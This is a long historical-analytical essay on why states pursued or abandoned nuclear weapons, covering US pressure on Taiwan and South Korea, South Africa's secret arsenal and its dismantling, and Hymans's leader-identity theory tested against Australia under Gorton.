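Taiwan's government had fled to the island after losing the Chinese civil war to the Communists, and it signed a defence treaty with the United States in 1954. In the 1950s, Eisenhower's vague nuclear threats arguably helped make Mao Zedong back down in two crises over the Taiwan Strait. After China's first nuclear test, in 1964, Mao might no longer fear such threats. President Chiang Kai-shek also expected Washington to improve relations with Beijing eventually.

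The embassy in Taipei reported in June 1966 that Chiang had overruled the official in charge of defence science, who thought a bomb impractical and too expensive. The programme formally began in 1967, centred on the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. The institute bought a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor and 25 tonnes of natural uranium fuel from Canada, and built a small reprocessing laboratory. The reactor started running in 1973 and could produce at least 10 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for two bombs.

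Taiwan tried to buy a larger reprocessing plant from the West German firm UHDE, but in 1973 Washington told both Taipei and Bonn that it objected, and Bonn made the firm pull out. Taiwan insisted that its intentions were peaceful. It had lost its seat at the United Nations to China, which made IAEA safeguards hard to impose. In late 1974 the CIA judged that Taiwan was working "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device after about five years.

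### Three rounds of pressure on Taipei

The Ford administration formally demanded in 1976 that Taiwan abandon its weapons work. Kissinger expected the foreign minister to promise that Taiwan would not build nuclear weapons or acquire its own reprocessing plant. He told the American ambassador not to express satisfaction with that promise, because he did not want Taipei to think the matter was closed.

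Within months, American intelligence had reports of further nuclear activity. Under Carter, the discovery of openings in the Canadian-supplied reactor that safeguards did not cover led to much harsher demands. Taiwan was to:

- put all its present and future nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States;
- end all work on the nuclear fuel cycle and convert any facility that could yield weapons material;
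- hand over its plutonium to the United States in return for compensation.

Taiwan accepted these terms. Carter's national security adviser said the effort had succeeded, but in the summer of 1978 the United States found and shut down a secret enrichment programme. Chiang Ching-kuo, who had succeeded his father as leader, complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

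Washington had little to offer Taiwan in return. When it recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, it ended its defence treaty with Taiwan and replaced the treaty with weaker commitments, mainly to sell arms. In the early 1980s Taiwanese scientists experimented with separating plutonium, and the institute began building a hot-cell facility where they could do more of this work. The programme ended in 1988, after the institute's deputy director, an informant for American intelligence, defected and described it. The United States and the IAEA closed the new facility, and Washington forced Taiwan to shut the Canadian-supplied reactor by threatening to stop deliveries of heavy water.

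Taiwan's interest had not quite disappeared. In July 1995, shortly after Chinese test missiles landed near the island, President Lee Teng-hui suggested reconsidering its nuclear policy. He later said that Taiwan could develop nuclear weapons but would not.

### An easy target, or a decisive threat?

Lanoszka accepts that American pressure stopped South Korea's programme in 1976, but objects to treating the case as proof that a protector can generally make its allies give up the bomb. He argues that South Korea was an easy target because its programme was at an early stage and its economy depended on American loans, trade and technology. Washington also wanted to demonstrate its commitment to non-proliferation after India's test.

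The figures support his point about dependence. Oil's share of South Korean energy use rose from 12 to 55 per cent between 1965 and 1975, and Park was counting on nuclear power to reduce that share. Two American companies, General Electric and Westinghouse, supplied more than 72 per cent of the reactors exported outside the Eastern bloc in those years. South Korea could hardly have found reactors and cheap loans on the same scale elsewhere.

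For those who think coercion was decisive, such as Miller and Gerzhoy, this dependence is part of the explanation and does not make the success any less real. They also have the stronger argument about 1976. Saigon had fallen the year before, North Korea was preparing for war, and Park thought an attack could come at any time. His reasons for wanting a bomb were at least as strong as when he began, so a change in the threat cannot explain why he stopped. Lanoszka himself makes the same point. It is harder to say how the pressure would have worked on an ally with its own reactor industry and a more advanced programme. West Germany had its own reactor industry, and it received no comparable ultimatum.

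Miller and Lanoszka disagree more sharply about Taiwan. A 1976 American law, the Symington Amendment, cut off economic and military aid to countries that imported or exported enrichment technology outside international safeguards. Miller argues that Taiwanese officials did not know how strictly Washington would apply it, and halted their work once they understood the penalties. Lanoszka objects that the secret enrichment programme came to light within a year of when they had supposedly learned this, and the plutonium work a decade later. He credits American intelligence instead. But American officials needed both intelligence to find out what Taiwan was doing and the threat of cutting off heavy water to give it a reason to stop.

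American pressure closed plants and cancelled purchases, but the relapses show that it did not remove the reasons for wanting them. Park and the two Chiangs began again when American protection weakened or they thought they could avoid notice. Their restraint therefore depended on being watched and on Washington's continued willingness to act. In Sweden, by contrast, the government itself refused to pay for the next stage of its programme, and its interest did not revive.

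Pressure of this kind can also become less effective with use. By the late 1970s French and West German firms were competing for reactor sales, and South Korea bought its ninth and tenth reactors from France. The United States had also helped train the engineers who would make South Korea less dependent. Reardon concludes that only assurances could reduce South Korea's wish for a bomb in the long run. The record after 1981 is consistent with that, but South Korea was also becoming richer and militarily stronger than the North, which would have reduced its need for a bomb.

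### South Korean policy in 2026

South Korea's government still refuses to build nuclear weapons, although the North now has them. Space War's *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation* reports that President Lee Jae Myung gave two reasons in June 2026. He argued that Japan and Taiwan would probably build them too, and that South Korea's export-dependent economy could not survive the sanctions. "We simply cannot afford to become like North Korea," he said. Those sanctions would be a larger version of the economic threat that persuaded Park.

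The government is instead seeking conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines under security agreements that Lee and Donald Trump reached in October 2025. The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) reports a survey of American adults in which 58 per cent supported the project and 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb.

*S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park 2026) reports that formal talks to carry out the agreements began in Seoul on 2 June 2026. On 6 November a committee of the South Korean arms agency approved the basic plan, which has work starting in 2027 and the first submarine entering service in the late 2030s. The Korea Times' *Arms review committee approves plan for nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) also reports that Washington has consented to reactors using uranium enriched to below 20 per cent,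 well short of weapons grade.

Nuclear fuel is hard to inspect aboard a submerged submarine. Article 14 of standard safeguards agreements lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives. South Korea has notified the IAEA that it wants to negotiate arrangements under that article and has restated its treaty commitments, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, welcomed the country's commitment to non-proliferation in November. The government has also proposed a bill that would write its non-proliferation pledge into domestic law and set out principles for the submarine project, according to The Express Tribune's *South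 Korea to enshrine nuclear non-proliferation pledge in law* (2026).

Trump has also backed civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, although Ford's officials spent 1975 trying to prevent reprocessing there. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk 2026) quotes specialists who expect closer scrutiny in Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November. *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official* (Lee 2026) reports a warning from Eliot Kang, a former American non-proliferation official, that talk of nuclear arms in South Korea could complicate the negotiations. Seoul still has no agreement on the supply of submarine fuel, so Washington has leverage over the project, much as it did through the loans for Kori-2.

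## Archival evidence: South Africa, the state that built weapons and dismantled them

South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes because they depended on a protector that could punish them. South Africa had no such protector. Its white minority government was isolated abroad because of apartheid, its system of racial rule. By 1989 it had finished six nuclear weapons, which it dismantled before admitting that they had existed.

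The record of that decision is uneven. The government destroyed about 12,000 programme documents, according to South African History Online's *The Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons* (2011). Historians therefore rely heavily on diplomatic files, interviews and the later accounts of participants, who had reputations to protect.

### From enrichment plant to bomb

South Africa mines a great deal of uranium, and enriched uranium sells for more than ore. In 1969 its scientists had encouraging results with their own enrichment method, which spun uranium gas inside a stationary tube. According to Stumpf (1995), who ran the state Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that later dismantled the weapons, this success led to the pilot plant known as the Y Plant. Construction began in 1971, and the whole plant was running by March 1977. Enrichment builds up slowly along the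 plant's chain of stages, so operators did not draw off the first highly enriched uranium, about 80 per cent uranium-235, until January 1978.

At the same time, South Africa worked on nuclear explosives, officially for the civil uses that the United States was also studying. When a 1974 report found such explosions feasible, Prime Minister John Vorster approved developing a device and a test site. Officials' dates for the start of the weapons programme range from 1974 to 1978. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes an American intelligence report that put it at 1973.

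The government's fears grew in the same years. A coup in Portugal in 1974 led to the independence of Angola and Mozambique, which South Africa had regarded as a buffer. Soviet-backed Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975 and eventually numbered 50,000. South Africa fought there too, with covert American help until Congress ended it in 1976. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, argue that these events convinced the government that it could not count on foreign support.

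### A weapon meant for Washington

In April 1978 Vorster approved a strategy with three phases:

1. South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb.
2. If enemy forces threatened its territory, it would consider secretly telling one or more major powers, such as the United States.
3. If they still did not intervene, it would consider announcing the weapon or testing one underground.

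The planners hoped that Western governments would step in to end a war rather than let it turn nuclear. They did not intend to use the weapons in battle, because they expected massive retaliation. South Africa never went beyond the first phase.

The bombs used the gun-type design, the simplest kind. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *PPNN Workshop, Zimbabwe, April 2-4, 1993* (1993), a record of a briefing by South African officials, describes an assembled bomb as 1.8 metres long and 65 centimetres across. Staff kept the components in separate vaults, and no single official had all the codes. South Africa planned seven devices so that a test could go ahead even if some failed.

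Production was slow. In August 1979 a chemical reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen that carried it stopped the Y Plant, which delivered no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, finished the first device at its new factory in December 1982 and then built fewer than one a year. Van Wyk and Möser suggest that a battle in Angola around the start of 1984, in which South African troops were outnumbered six to one, may have hastened the work. Stumpf's account offers little support for this, since it describes a pace that followed the supply of uranium. In September 1985 the government confirmed the limit of seven weapons and restricted work on more advanced designs mainly to theory.

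The weapons were cheap. Stumpf puts the total cost below 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The workshop record puts it at 700 to 800 million rand, less than half a per cent of the defence budget, and the staff at about 400 at any one time. Sweden's plan would have taken roughly ten times that share of its defence budget, but it covered 100 weapons and the means to deliver them.

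### Dismantling in secret

P. W. Botha, who had led the country since 1978, suffered a stroke in early 1989 and resigned that August. F. W. de Klerk formally succeeded him in September and promptly asked a group of ministers and senior officials to review the programme. He approved its end in principle that November, and the Y Plant closed in February 1990. His written order to dismantle the weapons is dated 26 February.

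The government meant to keep the past hidden. On 15 February 1990, J. W. L. de Villiers of the Atomic Energy Corporation proposed in *Phasing Out of the RSA's Nuclear Weapons Capability* that South Africa admit to making highly enriched uranium but not to making weapons. Technicians began dismantling the first device in July 1990 and had essentially finished by the end of June 1991. A retired professor of nuclear physics audited the work for de Klerk, but no foreign inspector was present. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. The last of the uranium from the bombs went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation in early September, days before the safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect.

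Domestic politics helps to explain why South Africa did not join the treaty until mid-1991, well over a year after the order to dismantle the weapons. De Klerk had legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released its leader, Nelson Mandela. He feared a revolt by white conservatives, and giving in to foreign demands would have made one more likely. Möser (2024), in *South African Movement towards NPT Signature, 1990–1991*, describes how de Klerk's diplomats turned accession into a regional project that neighbouring states would also join. The United States and the Soviet Union both pressed those neighbours to sign, which gave de Klerk a concession to show his critics.

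De Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993, a year after white voters backed his reforms in a referendum. In his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), he complained that rumours of hidden uranium were harming the country's nuclear exports. Washington and the ANC had suspected him of concealing parts of the programme. The Mail & Guardian's *SA the only country to have dismantled its nuclear weapons capability* (2021) recounts the conservative reaction, in which one member of parliament called him a traitor and Ferdinand Hartzenberg accused him of leaving the country open to foreign intervention.

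### Checking the uranium after the fact

The IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material, including what the Y Plant had produced long before inspections began. South Africa submitted its inventory in October 1991 without mentioning the weapons. The treaty applies to a state only from the date it joins, so it did not require the government to describe a programme that had already ended.

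Checking such an inventory meant accounting for all the uranium-235 that had entered the plant in natural uranium, whether it ended up in the enriched product, in the depleted uranium left over, or in losses. Far more of it was in the depleted uranium than in the bomb material, and nobody had measured that waste accurately because it was worth so little. If a plant left behind 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, for example, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured share of uranium-235 would amount to 10 kilograms of the isotope, enough for 12.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 per cent.

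Stumpf counted more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium from the Y Plant. The workshop record lists more than 600, apparently because it includes cylinders from a larger plant that made fuel for the Koeberg power station. Each cylinder needed two weeks of mixing before anyone could take a reliable sample. Mixing 600 cylinders one at a time would have taken 23 years.

Inspectors spent 21 months comparing the Y Plant's operating records with its declared output. South Africa had kept its material accounts when it destroyed the weapons drawings, and it let inspectors visit any site they asked to see. Three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, recalled in 1995 that the agency added nuclear weapons experts to its team after the 1993 speech, to confirm that the weapons programme had ended and that all its material was under safeguards. In September 1993 the IAEA found it reasonable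 to conclude that the Y Plant could have made only as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. The finding meant that the records and the declaration were consistent, and it depended on the government's cooperation. Checking would have been much harder if the government had falsified its operating records.

### Why de Klerk gave them up

De Klerk said South Africa gave up its weapons because the threat had gone. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba had agreed on independence for Namibia, which South Africa controlled, and on the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola. De Klerk told parliament that a deterrent had become "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations. *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid* (MacKinnon, 2025), a review of Möser's recent book, reports that Möser also gives the greatest weight to the end of the Cold War and the fading threat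 from Soviet- and Cuban-aligned neighbours.

The Angolan settlement fits the dates better than the fall of the Berlin Wall, which de Klerk also cited, because he ordered his review in September 1989 and the Wall fell that November. He also said that he had never seen the point of such a bomb in "a bush war". If so, the change of president mattered as well as the change in the threat. But he said this long afterwards, and as minister of mines he had sat on the cabinet committee that organised production of the weapons from 1978. In a 2017 interview with Möser, he said that events had taken away possible opponents' arguments for keeping the bomb. On that account, peace in Angola mainly made it easier to carry out a decision he already favoured.

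The best contemporary evidence of South Africa's wish to end its isolation is a foreign ministry paper of September 1988, a year before de Klerk took office and three months before the Angolan settlement. Van Wyk and Möser think either the foreign minister, Pik Botha, or his most senior official wrote it. The paper opposed Armscor, which wanted to develop the weapons further and keep the world uncertain about them. It argued that the bomb had not deterred the ANC's attacks, foreign boycotts or sanctions, and that there was no sensible target for it in the "sparsely populated openness of Africa". The ministry also doubted the strategy itself, because if South Africa confirmed that it had the bomb, the superpowers might attack first instead of coming to its aid. Debs and Monteiro's theory implies the same danger for any state whose unfinished or tiny arsenal is discovered.

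De Klerk later wrote that Pik Botha had urged him to release Mandela and give up the bomb to repair the country's foreign relations, and that he had already decided to do both. The foreign ministry had gained influence by negotiating the Angolan settlement, while the generals who had dominated P. W. Botha's government had lost influence. In April 1988, the CIA predicted that South Africa would probably join the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep its IAEA membership, trade in nuclear goods and regain its standing, but expected the benefits to be limited because most of the sanctions were a response to apartheid (CIA 1988). That explains why disarmament made more sense to de Klerk, who also intended to end apartheid, than it had to his predecessor.

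Others suspect that the government did not want the ANC to inherit nuclear weapons, and some officials certainly considered this. Richard Carter, a South African diplomat, recorded in *Main Points Arising from Luncheon on 14 November 1989* that the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the treaty quickly because the ANC might come to power. Niel Barnard, then head of the intelligence service, later called the prospect of an ANC government an important reason for dismantling the weapons, and mentioned Mandela's closeness to Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

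Evidence that de Klerk shared the concern is missing. Stumpf said he never got that impression and that de Klerk mainly wanted to avoid complicating the transfer of power. Möser found no support for the motive in the archives or in his interviews for his book, though MacKinnon objects that Möser made little use of ANC sources, which might have clarified the question. De Klerk's government also left the uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, in the country, which counts against the strongest version of this explanation. The ANC government has kept it despite American efforts to persuade it to give it up. By joining the treaty, however, de Klerk bound his successors to keep the uranium under inspection.

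American pressure is easier to connect with the treaty than with the decision to dismantle. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union urged South Africa to join the treaty at talks in Vienna in August 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament. South Africa had asked for talks the month before. President George H. W. Bush wrote to de Klerk about the treaty on 24 July 1990, and de Klerk's reply, *Letter from South African President De Klerk to President Bush* (1990), made a commitment to disarm. The order to dismantle was already five months old by then.

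Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the programme's technical side in person, found that its engineers, physicists and officers often worked at cross purposes and delivered the weapons too late to be of much use. By 1989 Armscor had come to prefer satellites and conventional delivery systems. This helps explain why de Klerk met so little resistance inside the government, but it would not have required him to destroy finished weapons.

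### One case, two lessons

Advocates of disarmament cite South Africa as proof that a government can stop wanting nuclear weapons even after building them, while sceptics of sanctions cite it as proof that an isolated state can build them. Both can be right because they are describing different periods.

*I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a recent book chapter, describes foreign efforts from 1975 to make South Africa join the treaty and open its plants to inspection. Their only success came in 1977, when South Africa cancelled a test that would not have used bomb-grade uranium, after the superpowers discovered the site in the Kalahari desert. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that South Africa's leaders blamed their isolation on apartheid, not on the nuclear programme. If they were right, ending the programme would have done little to reduce that isolation, and continuing it would have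 added little. In the terms of the theory section's worked example, the loss from discovery would then have been too small to deter them, however likely detection was.

Stumpf goes further and argues that pressure pushed South Africa towards the bomb. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor, which was under IAEA inspection, and kept the money already paid. It later refused to release enriched uranium for Koeberg. But the Y Plant was under construction by 1971, so the cut-off cannot explain where the capability came from. The Koeberg refusal followed a 1978 law. Vorster approved the strategy that same year, so the refusal probably came too late to influence him. The cut-off did give the Y Plant a civilian purpose, supplying the research reactor, and it deprived Washington of most of its leverage.

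South Africa also had more foreign help than the argument about sanctions suggests. Möser credits American technical help under Atoms for Peace with making the arsenal possible. De Klerk told parliament that no other country had supplied weapons technology or materials, but Liberman (2004), in *Israel and the South African Bomb*, finds firm evidence of cooperation with Israel on nuclear materials and delivery systems, and circumstantial evidence of cooperation on weapons technology. Sanctions would have been a greater obstacle for a state without uranium mines, trained engineers and earlier foreign help.

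The lesson about demand also has limits, because de Klerk was dismantling the political order that the weapons protected, and few governments do that. No inspectors had access to the Y Plant when he made the decision, so he was not acting out of fear that they would catch him. He needed inspectors afterwards because other governments would not restore nuclear trade until they believed the weapons were gone. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but American exporters still worried that the country was hiding uranium until de Klerk opened the records.

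## Comparative evidence: leaders' ideas of the nation, and Australia under Gorton

De Klerk ordered the end of South Africa's weapons within months of replacing P. W. Botha, and he later said that he had never seen the point of them. If so, it mattered who was president. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the political scientist Jacques Hymans built a theory on the idea that individual leaders matter in this way. He asks why any states have nuclear weapons, rather than the more usual question of why so few do, because he thinks most leaders of capable states never badly wanted them.

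Hymans doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty explains much restraint. For decades its inspectors visited only the sites a government declared, so a government that distrusted its neighbours had little reason to feel reassured and good reason to cheat, yet very few cheated. He counts capable states with the indicators of Meyer and Stoll, which Sagan found unreliable. He therefore probably overstates how many could have built a bomb, but his argument about inspections does not depend on the count.

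### Fear and pride

Hymans (2006), in *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, a chapter of the same book, argues that no one can foresee much about the effects of acquiring nuclear weapons. They may deter an enemy or provoke one, and allies may distance themselves. Because weighing the advantages and disadvantages gives no clear answer, leaders rely on their idea of what the nation is, which Hymans calls a "national identity conception". This conception has two dimensions.

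One dimension is how far the leader sets the nation against its main rival. Some leaders see the two as opposites, while others see both as part of something larger, as France and Germany might both belong to Europe. The other dimension is rank. A leader may think the nation is naturally the rival's equal, or that it never will be. Combining the two dimensions gives four types.

| Leader's idea of the nation | Emotion | Own bomb? | Other policies to expect |
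|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed to the rival, and its equal ("oppositional nationalist") | Fear and pride | Likely | Builds up nuclear industry; resists the treaty; may accept a protector for now |
| Opposed to the rival, but weaker ("oppositional subaltern") | Fear | Unlikely | Seeks a nuclear umbrella and keeps asking for firmer promises |
| Shares a community with the rival, and its equal ("sportsmanlike nationalist") | Pride | Unlikely | Builds up nuclear industry; resists the treaty; declines an umbrella |
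| Shares a community with the rival, but weaker ("sportsmanlike subaltern") | Neither | Unlikely | Joins the treaty; does not go out of its way for protection |

Important dealings with the rival bring back emotional memories of past wars and humiliations. Fear makes the leader rate the threat higher, think more crudely about what weapons can achieve, and want to act at once. It also makes the leader want to feel less afraid, and a powerful weapon can satisfy that wish even if it does not make the country safer. Pride makes the leader overrate what the nation can build, overlook the risk of accidents, and prefer to stand alone. A leader who feels both will decide quickly and without much calculation.

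In Hymans's account, an oppositional nationalist decides to build nuclear weapons only if the country has some nuclear experience and is in close contact with its rival, and the leader has a fair degree of control over the government. He therefore expects more leaders of this type than nuclear states.

On this account, the chance of being caught matters little. Most leaders would not build a bomb even in secret, and the few who badly want one do not make the calculation in the theory section's worked example. The account fits Park Chung-hee poorly, since he cancelled the French reprocessing plant when Washington threatened to withhold reactors and loans.

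### Scoring speeches

Hymans measures these ideas by coding leaders' speeches. He records which foreign country or group a leader most often compares the nation with, how often the leader places both in a wider community, and whether the leader speaks of the nation as the other's equal. He publishes his coding rules, so other researchers can repeat the coding.

Hymans applied the method to France, Australia, Argentina and India, and did research in each. By his reckoning, all four had the capacity to build the bomb by 1961, a stronger power to worry about and a well-placed atomic agency, so none of these factors can explain why only France and India built it. Alliances do not explain it either, because France built the bomb despite being a close American ally, while Argentina did not despite being diplomatically isolated.

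Hymans's scores fit France, India and Argentina better. He dates the French decision to 1954, under Pierre Mendès France, and the Indian one to 1998, under Atal Bihari Vajpayee, and classes both men as oppositional nationalists. Indian leaders in the tradition of Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, had the technical means for decades but did not take the final step. In Argentina he finds leaders who were proud but had little fear of Brazil, which would explain why the government wanted enrichment and rejected the treaty but did not want a bomb.

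Australia is the most useful of the four countries for testing the theory, because it had an oppositional nationalist as prime minister and still did not build nuclear weapons.

### Asking Britain for weapons

Robert Menzies, prime minister from 1949 to 1966, let Britain test nuclear weapons in Australia from 1952. He agreed without consulting his cabinet and asked for nothing in return, not even the data needed to judge the effects on people and land. Hymans (2000), in *Isotopes and Identity*, interprets this as an attempt to tie Britain to Australia's defence. Menzies feared Asian communism and thought Australia could not hold it off without what he called its "great and powerful friends".

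Walsh's *Surprise Down Under* (1997) traces the armed forces' campaign for nuclear weapons from 1956, when the air minister asked for nuclear bombs for the air force's Canberra and Sabre aircraft. That November the Defence Committee, the government's main body of military advisers, recommended asking Britain for low-yield weapons. The air force chief, Frederick Scherger, then lobbied his British counterpart directly, and in September 1957 the British chiefs of staff promised to support a sale.

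Several British ministries were keen to sell the bombs, partly because a country that bought them might also buy British bombers to carry them. But Menzies confessed to considerable doubts when he raised the matter with Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, in January 1958. By April he was so annoyed with the officers' private contacts that he had his defence minister forbid them. He wavered in August, telling a British minister that some tactical weapons would be inescapable, but in 1959 the cabinet rejected a proposal to acquire them.

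In 1961 Menzies made a much firmer request. Macmillan wanted Australian support for a nuclear test ban, and on 13 June the cabinet agreed to give it only if Britain accepted an obligation to supply Australia with a nuclear capability "if ever necessary". Macmillan replied that his agreements with Washington prevented this. The Nautilus Institute's *Australian nuclear weapons* treats the request as sarcasm, which is hard to reconcile with a formal cabinet decision. It is also hard to reconcile with the ministers' next step, which was to prepare a letter to the American secretary of state. They withdrew the letter when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September.

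Walsh attributes the request to pressure from the armed forces and the test ban's threat to the nuclear option, while Hymans attributes it to intelligence. A week before the cabinet met, the chiefs of staff had reported that China might explode a bomb by the end of the year. By 1963 they thought a test less imminent, and Australia signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty without asking for anything. The order of events supports Hymans's account of the timing, and he is also right that Menzies was asking for a stronger guarantee. Menzies wanted British bombs in an emergency, not a weapons programme of his own.

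After China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, neither Menzies nor his successor, Harold Holt, started a weapons programme. They sent troops to Vietnam alongside the Americans, and Holt agreed to host American bases for submarine communications and satellite warning. According to the theory, frightened leaders with little confidence in their own country should behave like this. Both governments still protected the option of building nuclear weapons. When the United States asked in 1966 to hand inspection of Australia's reactors to the IAEA, some ministers would rather have closed the main research reactor, and Holt agreed only after defence officials assured him that inspections would not directly affect a weapons programme.

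### Gorton, the treaty and the reactor

Holt disappeared while swimming in December 1967. His Liberal Party could not agree on either of the leading candidates and turned to John Gorton, a senator. Gorton had told the Senate in 1957 that Australia should have "some measure of atomic or hydrogen defence" because it could not rely entirely on American or British bombs. Few of his colleagues shared this view, and it was not why the party chose him.

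Within weeks his government had to decide whether to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At a meeting of the Defence Committee on 21 March 1968, James Plimsoll, the head of the external affairs department, argued that signing would help to restrain Indonesia and keep the Americans close. He also thought Australia could not achieve a credible deterrent of its own. Gorton's senior official, C. L. S. Hewitt, objected to foreign inspectors in Australian life, and Philip Baxter, the head of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission, said that Australia could build a deterrent if it wanted one. Even the defence department's representative thought Australia need not follow Washington on everything.

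According to an American report in the Nautilus Institute's *Australia nuclear proliferation history*, Gorton said, much as de Gaulle might have, that Australia could not count on American nuclear weapons under the ANZUS alliance if an enemy attacked or blackmailed it. He also disliked giving up the nuclear option for 25 years under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American arms control officials who visited Canberra in 1968 found the Australians very interested in how close to a weapon the treaty would let them get.

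Australia nevertheless signed in February 1970, before the treaty came into force. Walsh explains that a state signing at that stage was not bound until it ratified, whereas a later signatory would be bound at once. Signing therefore kept open the option of building nuclear weapons. Japan and West Germany had also just signed, which made Australia's refusal look isolated. Gorton said publicly that signature did not mean ratification, though he had earlier told the British high commissioner that it would be stupid to sign a treaty with no intention of ratifying it.

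Meanwhile Gorton was trying to obtain plutonium. In October 1969 he opened his election campaign with a plan for a 500-megawatt nuclear power station at Jervis Bay, on the New South Wales coast. The government wanted either a reactor that could run on Australian natural uranium or a bid that included enrichment technology. Hymans found that the minister who recommended the project expected it to produce six tons of plutonium over 25 years, which could go into future power reactors "or other special purposes". That is roughly 240 kilograms a year, enough for about 60 bombs annually, though not of the grade best suited to weapons.

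Officials had also costed a weapons programme. A power reactor producing enough plutonium for 30 bombs a year would take seven to ten years at most and cost 144 million Australian dollars. An enrichment plant for at least ten hydrogen bombs a year would cost 184 million. Gorton denied any link between Jervis Bay and weapons until 1999, when he said that the reactor could have provided electricity and, "if you decided later on", an atomic bomb.

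Hiding the purpose weakened the project. The commission's staff judged the bids on price and engineering because nobody had told them to consider anything else. The Canadian reactor was the best source of weapons plutonium, but the staff recommended a British design because the Canadian one had safety and technical drawbacks. One of the scientists later said that nobody in their right mind would try to make plutonium in the British reactor.

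### What stopped the Australian bomb

Gorton lost office in March 1971, before the cabinet had made a final decision on the reactor. His successor, William McMahon, postponed the reactor indefinitely, citing the treaty and the cost. But he did not ratify the treaty, and Australian teams continued to visit a French military enrichment plant to study a joint project. In December 1972 the Labor Party won its first national election since the 1940s. Gough Whitlam's new government ratified the treaty in January 1973 and cancelled the Jervis Bay reactor.

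The table sets these policies beside Hymans's description of each prime minister.

| Prime minister | Idea of Australia, according to Hymans | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Menzies, 1949–66 | Threatened and weak | Sought access to British weapons; no programme |
| Holt, 1966–67 | Threatened and weak | Relied on Washington; rejected a reactor with weapons potential |
| Gorton, 1968–71 | Threatened but capable | Resisted the treaty; promoted Jervis Bay |
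| McMahon, 1971–72 | Threatened and weak | Put off Jervis Bay; did not ratify |
| Whitlam, 1972–75 | Capable and not under threat | Ratified; cancelled Jervis Bay |

The match is close, but the American alliance, the cost and the rivalry between government departments could also explain the outcome.

The American alliance could explain why Australia looked for a bomb. Britain was withdrawing its forces from Asia, and in 1969 President Nixon told allies to carry more of their own defence. Lanoszka's theory, that allies turn to nuclear weapons when a protector pulls out troops, fits Gorton's term well. It does not explain why the interest ended, because the British did not come back and the Americans were leaving Vietnam when Whitlam ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nixon did not press Gorton hard to sign the treaty, even though McMahon, then external affairs minister, privately asked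 the Americans to do so. But according to *From Ambivalence to Influence*, a study of the negotiations, Australia demanded and received concessions on how the United States would interpret the treaty, which made signing easier without requiring anyone to give up the option of a bomb.

Cost alone cannot have stopped the weapons, since officials thought the programme affordable. Cost was a more serious objection to the reactor. The Age, reporting on cabinet papers, put the reactor's cost at $131.3 million and reported that the treasurer had warned of a loss of about $100 million. Ministers also worried about taking over the states' role as suppliers of electricity.

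That treasurer was McMahon. Because he had made the financial case against Jervis Bay before becoming prime minister, the effect of the change of leader is hard to separate from that of Treasury opposition. Walsh describes the episode as a contest between two coalitions, with the armed forces, the supply department and the atomic energy commission on one side and the external affairs department and the Treasury on the other. *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1945–1974* (Reynolds and Lee 2013), the foreign ministry's volume of documents, describes a similar division over the treaty.

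Hymans objects that departments pursuing their own interests would have pushed steadily for weapons, but the government took no steps to acquire them between 1961 and 1964. He adds that the atomic energy commission was divided over the reactor. Both points count against a purely bureaucratic account. Yet the departments' role explains how a prime minister who wanted the bomb failed to get even the reactor in three years, which Hymans's theory alone does not. Gorton stayed on as defence minister under McMahon, but this did not save the project.

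I think Gorton's arrival turned an occasional interest into a plan, and that ministers who did not want a bomb, or did not want to pay for the reactor, kept it from becoming a programme. Whitlam's election then made the choice lasting. His party had supported ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years, and his defence minister said repeatedly that he foresaw no threat to Australia for fifteen years. When the Liberals returned under Malcolm Fraser in 1975, they kept the treaty, although India had exploded a nuclear device the year before. Australia made this choice without having been caught in a violation, and inspections entered the debate mainly as a reason to stay out of the treaty.

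### Japan and other objections

*Three visions of the bomb* (2010), the most direct criticism of Hymans's account of Australia, argues that several ideas of nuclear weapons have coexisted there for decades instead of succeeding one another in neat phases. Menzies's faith in allied weapons, Gorton's wish for independence and Labor's wish for disarmament may all still have supporters. This criticism applies less to Hymans's 2006 version, because that version scores individual leaders instead of periods. The criticism does imply that Gorton's view could return with another leader.

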